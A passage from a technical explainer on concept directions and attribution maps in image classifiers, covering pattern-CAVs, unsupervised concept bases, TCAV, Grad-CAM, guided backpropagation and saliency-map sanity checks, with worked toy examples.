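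x = αs + βd.

Here x is a patch vector, α is the amount of the concept in it and s is the encoding direction. The distractor d stands for anything else that changes the activations, such as noise or another concept, and β is its amount.

For the fur and carpet channels of the toy layer, let α be the amount of dog in a patch and β the amount of shaggy carpet. A dog activates only the fur channel, so s = (1, 0). Shaggy carpet activates both, so d = (1, 1). A patch with α = 3 and β = 2 has the vector (5, 2).

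To read α, we need weights w that respond to the dog (w·s = 1) and ignore the carpet (w·d = 0). Only w = (1, −1) does both, and it gives 5 − 2 = 3, the right amount of dog. Pushing the patch vector along w is a different matter:

| | Patch vector | Dog (α) | Carpet (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| After adding s = (1, 0) | (6, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| After adding w = (1, −1) | (6, 1) | 5 | 1 |

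Adding s adds one unit of dog and leaves the carpet unchanged, while adding w adds two units of dog and removes one unit of carpet. So w, the best detector of the dog, is the wrong direction to add if only the dog should change. If the distractor were at right angles to s, the same direction could both detect the dog and add it.

The angle between the two directions also depends on the scale of each channel. This scale is arbitrary because the next layer can cancel any rescaling. If the fur channel's responses were ten times larger, then s = (10, 0), d = (10, 1) and w = (0.1, −1), and the angle between s and w would grow from 45 to 84 degrees. Pahde and colleagues prove that in logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, multiplying a channel by γ divides its weight by γ. Putting all channels on the same scale before training reduces the problem, but they note that researchers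 often skip this step.

Real activations also contain noise that no weights can cancel, and this noise changes the best weights. Suppose the carpet's contribution has variance 1 along its own direction, and each channel has independent noise with variance σ². With the fur weight fixed at 1, the formula that Pahde and colleagues derive gives a carpet weight of −0.5/(σ² + 0.5). This weight is close to −1 when σ² is small, −0.5 when σ² = 0.5, and close to 0 when σ² is very large. The vector s stays at (1, 0) in every case. A classifier's normal therefore depends on the noise and on the distractors in the training images, even if the network's encoding of the dog stays the same.

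### Estimating the encoding direction

If we can read the amount of a concept as z = w·x, we can estimate its encoding direction with the formula that Doumanoglou and colleagues credit to Haufe and Kindermans and their colleagues:

ŝ = cov(x, z) / var(z).

For each channel, this is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the channel's response from z. In the example, z = α. If dogs and carpets occur independently, the slope is 1 for the fur channel, whose response is α + β, and 0 for the carpet channel, whose response is β. The estimate is therefore (1, 0), which is correct.

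Pahde and colleagues use the concept labels in place of z and call the result a pattern-CAV. With yes-or-no labels, it is the same as the difference of means from the previous section. Under the signal–distractor model, the difference of means estimates the direction that writes the concept, while a classifier's weights estimate the direction that reads it. Some of the 26 to 36 degrees that Schmalwasser and colleagues found between the two kinds of CAV may therefore reflect a real difference between these directions.

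Pahde and colleagues tested the estimate using concepts they could add to images and remove from them. They added timestamps to 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20 per cent of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with interchangeable parts. For each image, they took the true direction to be the difference between the activations with and without the concept. The pattern-CAV had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than an SVM's weights did in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, but the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

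Part of this success follows from arithmetic, because the average of the individual changes equals the difference between the two averages. A pattern-CAV fitted to the same image pairs that supply the true directions is therefore exactly the average true direction (before scaling), and one fitted to new pairs should be close to it. How far the SVM's weights diverge from that average is more informative.

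### Concepts that occur together

The estimator assumes that the distractor varies independently of the concept. Suppose instead that dogs often lie on carpets, so that β = 0.5α + noise. The slope for the carpet channel is now 0.5 and the slope for the fur channel is 1.5. The estimate becomes

(1.5, 0.5) = s + 0.5d,

which is the dog direction plus half of the carpet direction. It is 18 degrees from s, so it is still closer than w, at 45 degrees. But a push along it adds carpet as well as dog. The decoding direction is unaffected: (1, −1) still reads α exactly, however often the two things occur together.

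In FunnyBirds, the other parts of each bird vary at random, so the assumption roughly holds by design. It may not hold in ordinary photographs. A difference of means for "headboard" would include a good deal of the "bedroom" direction, and using more photographs of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of that mixture. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work.

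### Sensitivity along a classifier's normal

The choice of direction can reverse the result of a sensitivity test. Suppose a network's score for "living room" is α + 3β, or fur + 2 × carpet in terms of the two channels, so a dog helps a little and a carpet helps a lot. A step along s raises the score by 1, but a step along w changes it by 2 − 3 = −1 because the loss of carpet outweighs the extra dog. The TCAV score for dogs along w would therefore be 0, although adding a dog raises the "living room" score for every image.

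If the score depended only on the carpet, a step along w would still lower it, so the test would wrongly indicate that dogs affect the score. Repeating the test with new random images would not reveal the error if those images contained the same carpets. With the estimate (1.5, 0.5), the same network would appear to respond positively to dogs, for the reason given above.

Pahde and colleagues show the effect in two dimensions. Their classifier has weights (1, −1) and their concept has direction (1, 1), so the concept cannot affect the score. When they rotated the distractor, the sensitivity along the SVM's normal changed, but the sensitivity along the pattern-CAV stayed at 0.

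They equate a sensitivity of 0 with a TCAV score of 0.5. But with a linear classifier, a pattern-CAV whose sensitivity is slightly off 0, as it would be in a finite sample, gives a score of 0 or 1. A better direction corrects the size of the sensitivity, but the TCAV score can still lose that correction because it counts only signs.

A further test used networks trained on ten classes of FunnyBirds, each defined by a single part, such as the wings or the beak, so the networks had to use that part. The test measured how far each TCAV score was from 0.5. Pattern-CAVs reached the maximum distance, 0.5, in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while classifier-based CAVs fell short. In ResNet18, all the methods reached the maximum.

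This measure ignores the sign, so a CAV that wrongly implied that wings lower the score of every bird in the wing class would also get the maximum value. Pahde and colleagues show examples in VGG16 where noise in the SVM's weights made the overall sensitivity to wings negative. The heatmaps are better evidence. Multiplying the gradient by the pattern-CAV at each position highlighted the right part of the bird in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, whereas the SVM's weights gave scattered positive and negative values.

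### Removing a concept that a network should ignore

Researchers also use concept directions to stop a network from relying on an unwanted cue. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with an extra loss, (∇h·v)², which penalises any change in the class score along the direction v.

The toy example shows why v has to be the encoding direction. With v = w = (1, −1), the penalty is zero for the score fur + carpet, which equals α + 2β and still depends on the dog. With v = s = (1, 0), the penalty is zero only if the score ignores the fur channel, so the score must be a multiple of β.

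In two of the networks, the accuracy on test images that all contained the inserted cue was as follows:

| Network and cue | Before correction | SVM's weights | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, timestamp | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| ResNet18, brightness | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 54% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |

In VGG16, the pattern-CAV reduced the share of an attribution map that fell on the timestamp from 62 to 26 per cent, while four kinds of classifier reduced it only to between 54 and 60 per cent. For real sticking plasters on the skin, the pattern-CAV reduced the share from 51 to 31 per cent, and the classifiers reduced it to between 43 and 50 per cent.

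The correction sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images. With the pattern-CAV for the timestamp, ResNet18's accuracy fell from 84 to 76 per cent, but with the SVM's weights it fell by only 2 points. EfficientNet-B0 lost 5 points on clean X-rays. The timestamp result may have occurred because only melanoma pictures had timestamps. If the comparison images came from every class, the difference of means would contain features of melanoma, and the penalty would discourage the network from using them. Pahde and colleagues suggest a similar cause for the result on brightened X-rays in ResNet18, the one case in the table where the SVM did better.

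Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the two directions without retraining. They trained a small network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks, and stamped the word "rook" on half of the rook images. When they stamped every test image, the network labelled every piece a rook, and its accuracy fell from 93 to 34 per cent. They then subtracted the stamp's encoding direction wherever a detector found the stamp. Accuracy on the stamped images rose to 65 per cent, and accuracy on clean images was 92 per cent.

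Replacing the encoding direction with the decoding direction, at the same step size, brought no improvement. Nine out of ten random directions did not help either, and the tenth added 15 points. The step size was chosen to suit the encoding direction, so a different step along the decoding direction might have helped. Still, the experiment isolates the choice of direction better than retraining does, because everything else in the network stays the same.

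The classifier's weights remain the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present. Pahde and colleagues give the example of concept bottleneck models, which convert an image's activations into concept scores and then predict the class from those scores.

### Directions first, names afterwards

In the chess experiment, Doumanoglou and colleagues found both directions without using labels for which images had the stamp, but the encoding direction still had a cosine of 0.99 with the pattern-CAV that they computed from those labels. Their approach grew out of an earlier method by Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, which starts from the observation that a patch of a photograph shows only a few of the things that people could name. It might show a car and the colour red, but not sky, a tree or the colour blue. If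 every direction in a set stands for one concept, most of the detectors should therefore be inactive at any given patch.

The 2023 method searches for directions with this property. Each detector has a weight vector w_i, a threshold b_i and a margin M_i, and its response to a patch vector x is

y_i = sigmoid((w_i·x − b_i)/M_i).

The training loss has four parts:

- The responses at a patch, scaled to add up to 1, should have low entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Three detectors with the responses 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.57 bits, and three equal responses have 1.58.
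- The strongest response should be close to 1. Entropy alone cannot ensure this, because 0.09, 0.005 and 0.005 have the same proportions as before, although no detector has found anything.
- Every detector should respond to a minimum share of the patches. Otherwise one detector could claim all of them.
- The margin between positive and negative patches should be wide.

Network Dissection labels each direction only after training. Doumanoglou and colleagues then measure the quality of a set of directions with two sums. S¹ adds up the IoU of every detector, while S² includes only the best detector for each label. Ten "tree" detectors, each with an IoU of 0.1, together add 1 to S¹ and 0.1 to S².

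With all four parts of the loss, the new directions had a higher S¹ than the network's own filters in ResNet18, VGG16, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Without the minimum share of patches, their S¹ was lower than that of the filters in both networks where this was tested.

They also compared their directions with those from Interpretable Basis Decomposition (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), which trains one linear classifier per concept on labelled patches. The directions found without labels had a higher S¹ and a lower S² than the supervised ones. The higher S¹ is weak evidence for Doumanoglou and colleagues' suggestion that one direction may be too few for some concepts. Each unsupervised direction is given whichever label fits it best, so many directions can share a few easy labels, while each supervised direction has to detect its own concept, however difficult. In VGG16, even the ordinary filters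 had a higher S¹ than the supervised directions.

### Why decoding directions need not be at right angles

The 2023 method forces all its weight vectors to be at right angles to each other. Doumanoglou and colleagues reason that "car" and "red" are independent, so the vector that detects one should have no component along the vector that detects the other. They admit that this reasoning fails for concepts that belong together, such as a car and its wheels.

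In the toy example, the assumption that weight vectors are perpendicular fails for independent concepts too. The weights that read the dog, (1, −1), and the weights that read the carpet, (0, 1), are 135 degrees apart. Any pair of perpendicular weight vectors would read at least one of the amounts wrongly. To read both correctly, each weight vector must be perpendicular to the other concept's encoding direction, as it is here, where (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0 and (0, 1)·(1, 0) = 0.

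Doumanoglou and colleagues support the constraint by reporting that the supervised directions are on average 86 degrees apart in ResNet18 and 88 degrees apart in VGG16. But random directions in a 512-dimensional space are also typically within about 3 degrees of a right angle, so the average is weak evidence that the constraint suits any particular pair. The closest pair in ResNet18 was only 45.5 degrees apart.

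The 2025 method drops the constraint and learns the directions in pairs. It models a patch vector as a sum over many concepts and distractors, and requires each decoding direction to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of all the other concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues estimate the encoding directions with the covariance formula, but use only the patches in which the detector finds the concept. Cars and trees, for example, exclude each other, so a patch with a lot of car has little tree, and an estimate for "car" from all patches would contain some negative tree.

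This helps if the two concepts are linked only through being present or absent, but not in the example with β = 0.5α + noise. No matter how we select patches by their amount of dog, the amount of carpet in them still rises with the amount of dog at a slope of 0.5, so the estimate is still (1.5, 0.5).

### Using the network's uncertainty

A set of directions can match how patches cluster but be only weakly related to the network's predictions. Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens first tried to connect the two in 2024, in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*. For each patch that a detector accepted, they moved the patch vector back past that detector's threshold, and they trained the directions so that this move left the network as uncertain as possible. In ResNet50, S¹ rose by only 6 per cent but S² rose by 46 per cent, from 18.5 to 26.9, so the gain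 was mostly in the range of concepts.

The 2025 version, called uncertainty region alignment, moves every patch vector to a point where all the detectors are exactly at their thresholds. The network then processes the altered patches, and the loss is lower for directions that make its output more uncertain between the classes. The reasoning is that if the directions capture what the network uses, its output should not favor any class when every concept is borderline.

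There are two ways to reach such a point. Suppose we have only the dog detector, with a threshold of 1, and the patch vector (5, 2), which contains 3 units of dog and 2 of carpet. The nearest point at the threshold is (4, 3), which has 1 unit of dog but 3 of carpet. The carpet increases because the shortest route runs along the decoding direction. The constrained version moves along the encoding direction instead and reaches (3, 2), which also has 1 unit of dog but keeps the carpet at 2.

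The hypothesis behind this loss may not always hold, because a network could favour a class for reasons outside the set of directions. Training would then distort the directions so that the output favours no class. The constrained version increased the number of encoding directions with a significant effect on at least one class from 93 to 673 out of 1,120 in EfficientNet and from 370 to 1,353 out of 1,792 in ResNet50. In ResNet18, the number hardly changed (291 to 304), and the number of significant direction-class pairs fell from 2,104 to 1,692. Because the loss selects for directions that affect the output, the increases are not independent evidence that the directions are right. The constrained version also adds the requirement about perpendicular directions, which may account for some of the difference.

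### Tests with known and unknown directions

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions. Each "image" had two patches, each containing one concept, and the pair of concepts determined its class. Given the true amounts of each concept, the ordinary covariance formula recovered the encoding directions imperfectly, while the version restricted to patches containing the concept recovered them perfectly.

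Without any labels, the full method found one detector per concept, each with an IoU of 1, and again recovered the encoding directions. Without the requirement about perpendicular directions, the detectors still found the same three concepts, but the typical error in the measured amounts rose from 0.06 to 0.31, and the encoding directions became less accurate. Perfect detection therefore does not guarantee that a direction measures the amount of a concept correctly. The artificial data follow the signal–distractor model exactly, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but it does not show whether they hold in trained networks.

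Trained networks have no known encoding directions to compare the estimates with, so the researchers took images containing a concept, altered the pixels step by step to increase the detector's response, and recorded how the patch vectors moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90 per cent of the estimated encoding directions had a cosine above 0.7 with the direction of this movement. That is reasonable agreement, although two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart.

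### Concept contribution maps

With both directions, one can calculate how much each concept at each position contributed to one prediction. Doumanoglou and colleagues do this for networks that average the patch vectors of the last convolutional layer and then take a weighted sum, with the weights c for the class in question. For concept i at position p, the contribution is

(c·ŝ_i) × (amount of concept i at p − amount in the baseline).

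The factor c·ŝ_i is the change in the class score per unit of the concept. Calculating it requires the encoding direction, and calculating the amounts of the concept requires the decoding direction. The baseline is the version of the image in which every detector is at its threshold. A concept contribution map shows these values as a heatmap, with one map per concept.

Take the living-room score again, with c = (1, 2), and the patch vector (5, 2). With a threshold of 1 for both dog and carpet, the baseline is (2, 1). The calculation is:

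| Concept | Effect per unit (c·s or c·d) | Amount minus baseline | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Carpet | 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 |

The contributions add up to 5, which equals the patch's score minus the baseline's, 9 − 4. (In a real image, averaging also divides each patch's contribution by the number of positions.) If we had used the decoding direction to calculate the effect per unit, we would have got c·w = −1, and the dog would have appeared to lower the living room score.

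A missing concept can also contribute. If trains lower the score for "baseball field", an image with less of the "train" concept than the baseline gets a positive contribution from it. The maps therefore do not simply show where each concept is.

For a photograph that ResNet18 correctly classified as a baseball field, the score was 19.7, against a baseline close to 0. The largest positive contributions came from the batter's box, the baseball stadium, and the absence of trains and forest roads. The directions explained all but 0.28 of the score, but only after a correction for training that had not fully converged. This correction has nothing to do with the image, yet it reversed the sign of several contributions, including the one for "train", which is among the four largest.

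### What labels add

The table compares the 2025 method with supervised classifiers in the style of Interpretable Basis Decomposition, in the last convolutional layer of ResNet18. Precision is the share of accepted patches that show the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's patches that the detector accepts.

| | Supervised | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.20 |
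| Average precision | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Average IoU | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An unsupervised detector is usually right when it responds, but it misses four fifths of the concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that the pressure for few responses per patch may be a cause. Using labels to choose new thresholds raised recall to 0.43 and lowered precision to 0.60. The thresholds cannot fully explain the difference, because average precision takes all possible thresholds into account and is also much lower, so the directions themselves fit the labels less well. Combining all the detectors with the same name raised recall to 0.35, so some of them cover different examples of one concept.

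The comparison covers only concepts that the unsupervised method had already found, which favours that method. Of its 512 directions in this layer, 407 matched a label well enough to be named, and they had 269 different names. Of the layer's 512 filters, 414 were named, but they had only 204 different names. Learning directions without labels therefore found more concepts than inspecting the filters did, and its detectors covered 86 per cent of the patches, compared with 49 per cent for the filters.

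Doumanoglou and colleagues also report that their encoding directions influence the network more than pattern-CAVs for the same concepts. The pattern-CAV had more influence in only 34 per cent of the combinations of concept and class, and they treat any figure below 50 per cent as evidence that pattern-CAVs are less influential. But their formula counts a win for the pattern-CAV only if it beats every unsupervised direction with the same concept name, and it counts ties as losses. A pattern-CAV competing with two equally influential directions would win a third of the time. Since the 407 directions share 269 names, equally influential pattern-CAVs would win between 40 and 50 per cent of the time overall, so the gap in influence is smaller than a comparison with 50 per cent suggests.

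The main practical advantage is that nobody has to think of a concept in advance. For example, a researcher who did not suspect the chess network's stamp would not have collected images of it. The drawback is that a researcher cannot ask for a particular concept. The researcher also has to choose the number of directions, and the stamp was described as being found with a set of six. If a search returns no direction for "wheel", the network may have no such direction, or the search may have divided wheels among "car", "bicycle" and several unnamed directions. A researcher with labelled images of wheels can at least fit a direction to them and measure how well it works.

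## Attribution maps for one prediction compared with learned concepts

Attribution methods start from a single prediction, such as the label "bicycle" for one photograph. A researcher cannot tell from a wheel direction's high IoU whether the network relied on a wheel to make that prediction. Attribution methods take one output of the network, usually the score for a class, and divide responsibility for it among the parts of the image. The result is an attribution map, with a number for every pixel or for every position of a layer's grid. These methods need no concept labels, because the network itself computes the score.

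### The gradient of a class score

The map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is the gradient of the class score S with respect to the image x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Each number gives the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation computes all the numbers in a single backward pass. It starts with the value 1 at the score and works back through the layers, multiplying by the weights. A ReLU unit that was active for this image passes the value it receives on unchanged, and an inactive unit sets it to zero.

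A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose the toy network adds up each channel's responses over the four positions and computes its score for the class "dog" as

0.5 × fur + 0.5 × muzzle + 0.4 × carpet.

The carpet channel could have gained its weight from training photographs in which most dogs were indoors. Its gradient is 0.4 in both toy images, although image 2 contains no carpet. Multiplying the gradient by the channel's response gives the channel's contribution, which is 0.8 out of a total score of 2.3 in image 1 and zero in image 2. Some attribution methods therefore multiply the gradient by the pixel values. Integrated gradients does this too, but first averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one.

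### Guided backpropagation

Pixel gradients tend to look like noise. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which produces much cleaner pictures by changing how the gradient passes backward through each ReLU. It combines the ordinary gradient rule with the rule used by the DeconvNet, a method from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that runs a network's operations in reverse to trace an activation back to the pixels.

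If x is the unit's input on the forward pass and R is the signal that arrives from the layer above, the three rules, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets side by side, are:

- gradient: pass on R if x > 0, otherwise 0;
- DeconvNet: pass on R if R > 0, otherwise 0;
- guided backpropagation: pass on R if both x > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0.

| Input x | Signal R from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
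|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative signal comes from a unit that lowers the output under study. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals, leaving only the paths that raise the output. It is called "guided" because this blocking acts as an extra signal from the higher layers.

Blocking these signals can reverse the sign of a pixel's attribution. Suppose two units, u and v, both copy the brightness of one pixel, and the class score is u − 3v. Brightening the pixel by 1 lowers the score by 2, so the gradient is −2. Guided backpropagation blocks the path through v and gives +1, so the picture would show the pixel as evidence for the class even though it counts against it.

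### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the grid still records location. For a class with score y and a layer with Z positions, the method has two steps:

1. Average the gradient of each channel over all positions: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_p ∂y/∂a_k(p).
2. Add up the activation maps with these averages as weights and set negative results to zero: map(p) = max(0, α₁a₁(p) + … + α_K a_K(p)).

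In some networks, each class score is a weighted sum of the layer's channel averages. There, α is the list of class weights (up to a constant factor), and Grad-CAM gives the same map as an older method, class activation mapping (CAM). Networks with more layers after the grid have no such list, so Grad-CAM uses weights computed from the gradient, which can change from one image to the next.

Averaging the gradient discards information in networks whose later layers treat positions differently. If a score were the fur response at position 1 minus the fur response at position 3, the fur gradients would be 1, 0, −1 and 0. Their average is zero, so Grad-CAM would show a blank map even though both positions affect the score.

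Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM maps locate objects in ImageNet photographs. They kept the part of each map above 15 per cent of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. On VGG-16, the error was 56.5 per cent for Grad-CAM and 61.1 per cent for boxes from the pixel gradient. These errors include the 30.4 per cent of images that the network misclassified. Among the correctly classified images, about 62 per cent of the Grad-CAM boxes and 56 per cent of the gradient boxes were correct. The test measures whether a map finds the object, but if a network relied on the background, a correct attribution map would highlight the background instead.

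### The same sum with different weights

Grad-CAM and Net2Vec both multiply each channel by a weight and add the results at every position. Grad-CAM takes its weights from one class score on one image, and Net2Vec fits its weights to concept labels on many images. In toy image 1, where the dog fills positions 1 and 2, the results are:

| | Weights for fur, muzzle, carpet | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
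|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for the class "dog" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Concept vector for "dog" | 1, 1, −2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The Grad-CAM map is brightest at position 3, the shaggy carpet, where the fur and carpet filters both respond. The two carpet positions supply 1.3 of the score of 2.3, or 57 per cent. The map segments the dog poorly but accounts for the score exactly, so it would show a researcher whether the network had learned to rely on carpets. The concept vector marks the dog perfectly without showing that the carpet raised the score.

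The two are easy to confuse because they use the same names. "Dog" in the first row is an output of the network, while "dog" in the second is a label that people put on pixels. A Grad-CAM map for "dog" can highlight a lead, a carpet or a food bowl without any error in the method.

The sensitivity that Kim and colleagues measure in TCAV is proportional to the dot product of the Grad-CAM weights and the concept direction. This is because adding εv at every position, where v is a pooled CAV and ε is small, changes the class score by about εZ Σ_k α_k v_k. In the toy network, the direction (1, 1, −2), scaled to length 1, gives 0.08 per position and (1, 1, 0) gives 0.71, with the same Grad-CAM weights.

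### One image or many, with labels or without

Two choices separate most of the methods: whether the weights come from one image or many, and whether anyone has to label concepts.

| | From one image | From many images |
|---|---|---|
| **No concept labels** | Input gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM | The directions that Doumanoglou and colleagues learn from activations |
| **Concept labels** | The weights that Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade fit to a single image with Net2Vec's loss | Network Dissection, Net2Vec, CAVs, pattern-CAVs, concept regions |

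A result from the left column may not hold for another photograph. A vector fitted to one dog's mask can use any feature that happens to separate that dog from that background, as the toy weights did when image 2 left the carpet weight undetermined. The methods in the top row don't name what they find, so a person has to interpret a map or a set of images. TCAV needs a CAV from the bottom right cell and a gradient from the top left one. Concept contribution maps also use two cells, with directions learned from many unlabelled images and contributions calculated for a single image.

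### Attribution maps from networks that have learned nothing

People usually judge an attribution map by whether it highlights something sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps after each step with the originals. A network with random weights cannot tell a bird from a lorry, so a map that stays the same throughout cannot explain how the trained network tells them apart.

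In their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. The tests covered Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
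| Grad-CAM | map changes | map breaks into disconnected pieces |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | signs become unrelated to the originals, but the object stays visible | signs change, but the digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | no visible change | some change, but most of the digit is still marked as positive |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation picture, also did not change when the weights were random. Selvaraju and colleagues designed it to add fine detail, and note that it highlights the stripes for the class "tiger cat". That detail comes from guided backpropagation, which would show stripes in that region whether or not the network used them.

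Gradient × input shows the shape of a digit even when the gradient is replaced by random numbers, because the background pixels are zero and stay zero whatever they are multiplied by. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like those of some attribution methods. In a network with a single convolutional filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even when the filter is random.

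Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than it looks in the table. By one similarity measure, which compares the local structure of two pictures, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM also multiplies gradients by activations, so even with random channel weights it adds up activation maps whose shapes come from the image, and enlarging a small grid makes all the results smooth.

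### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input. A small example illustrates the main idea, using a patch of two pixels with brightness (2, 1) and eight filters whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in eight evenly spaced directions, starting with (1, 0). Each filter appears twice, and the class score gives one copy a weight of +1 and the other −1, so this "class" carries no information.

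Only filters that point to the same side as the patch are active. Here they are (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). The three rules then give:

- gradient: both copies of every active filter count, with opposite signs, so the sum is (0, 0);
- DeconvNet: only the copies with a weight of +1 count, but in all eight directions, which also cancel to (0, 0);
- guided backpropagation: only the positive copies of the active filters count, and they add up to (2.41, 1).

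The last result points within about 4 degrees of the patch, and it stays exactly the same if we swap the weights of the two copies to make a different class. Computing this result for every patch redraws the image.

Nie and colleagues prove the general version for a network with one convolutional layer and random, normally distributed weights. As the number of filters grows, guided backpropagation approaches the input image, while the gradient and the DeconvNet approach random noise. Larger patches require more filters, and about a thousand are enough for a close match when each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. Convolution is essential to the effect because it keeps the patches small. In their experiments, a random network with 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels gave a clearer picture than a network with 70,000 units that each received the whole image.

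The DeconvNet produces recognisable pictures when the network includes max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window. An inactive filter seldom has the largest response, so pooling sends the backward signal mostly to active filters. This makes the DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation.

The proof assumes random weights, so it does not cover trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that training makes the convolutional layers drop some patches, such as those without edges, and that the remaining patches appear in the attribution map whichever class is chosen. They support this partly by comparing two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, whose weights have similar histograms. This is weak evidence, because two units can have the same distribution of weights but apply them to quite different inputs.

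The experiments are more convincing. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching to another class changed the gradient map of VGG-16 far more than the guided picture. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but the guided picture hardly at all. Randomising the fully connected layers, which turn the image's features into class scores, made almost no difference to the guided picture, but randomising the first convolutional layer blurred it.

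### What the randomisation tests can decide

Guided backpropagation does better on a different test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks learn to name one or the other. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer the gradient. The paper concludes that the outcome of the original tests depends on the data.

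The two findings are compatible. The edges of the other shape are of little use for naming digits, so the convolutional layers of a network trained only on that task may drop them. Guided backpropagation would then show which parts of an image pass through a network's layers, and comparing two networks would reveal a difference. Nie and colleagues compared two classes within one network, where the same layers filter the image for both. Their result is the relevant one for explaining why a particular network answered "dog" instead of "cat".

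Passing a randomisation test is also weaker evidence than failing one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that all methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights. It suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, and the result depends on how the experimenter draws the weights. Some of the change in a map may therefore be noise. A useless method that multiplied the image by an arbitrary function of the weights would also pass.

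The criticism extends to some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which several concept methods use. LRP starts with the class score and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units below in proportion to their contributions, so two units that contributed 3 and 1 receive three quarters and one quarter. One variant, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025), Sixt and colleagues showed that this rule multiplies a long chain of non-negative matrices, and that such a product converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. Choosing another class would then change the map's brightness but not its pattern.

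Zheng and colleagues group the z⁺ rule and guided backpropagation into one family of methods, whose backward pass removes negative terms and so brings the result closer to the input. They prove that this reconstruction requires only random weights with no preferred direction, not the normally distributed weights that Nie and colleagues assumed. They also interpret the reconstruction more favourably, as showing the input information that the network uses for its decision. That interpretation explains little about a random network, because the network's decision is unrelated to what the image shows.

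### Dividing a class score among concepts

An attribution map shows that position 3 mattered without saying whether it mattered as fur or as carpet. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the 2018 method of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, answers this by rewriting the class weights in terms of concept vectors. It learns one vector q for each concept from labelled images, then looks for a few of them that add up to nearly the weight vector w of a class:

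w ≈ s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + s_n q_n.

The concept vectors come from the whole dataset, and the method finds the coefficients s once for each class. For a particular image, it only projects the patch vectors onto each concept vector and multiplies by the coefficient. This gives one map per concept, and the maps add up to the class's map, except for the contribution of any part of w that the concepts don't explain.

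For the toy class, the vectors (1, 1, −2) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1) for "carpet" reproduce the weights exactly, with the coefficients 0.5 and 1.4. The vector (1, 1, 0) for "dog" does so too, with 0.5 and 0.4. In image 1, the two decompositions are:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, using (1, 1, −2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Carpet | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
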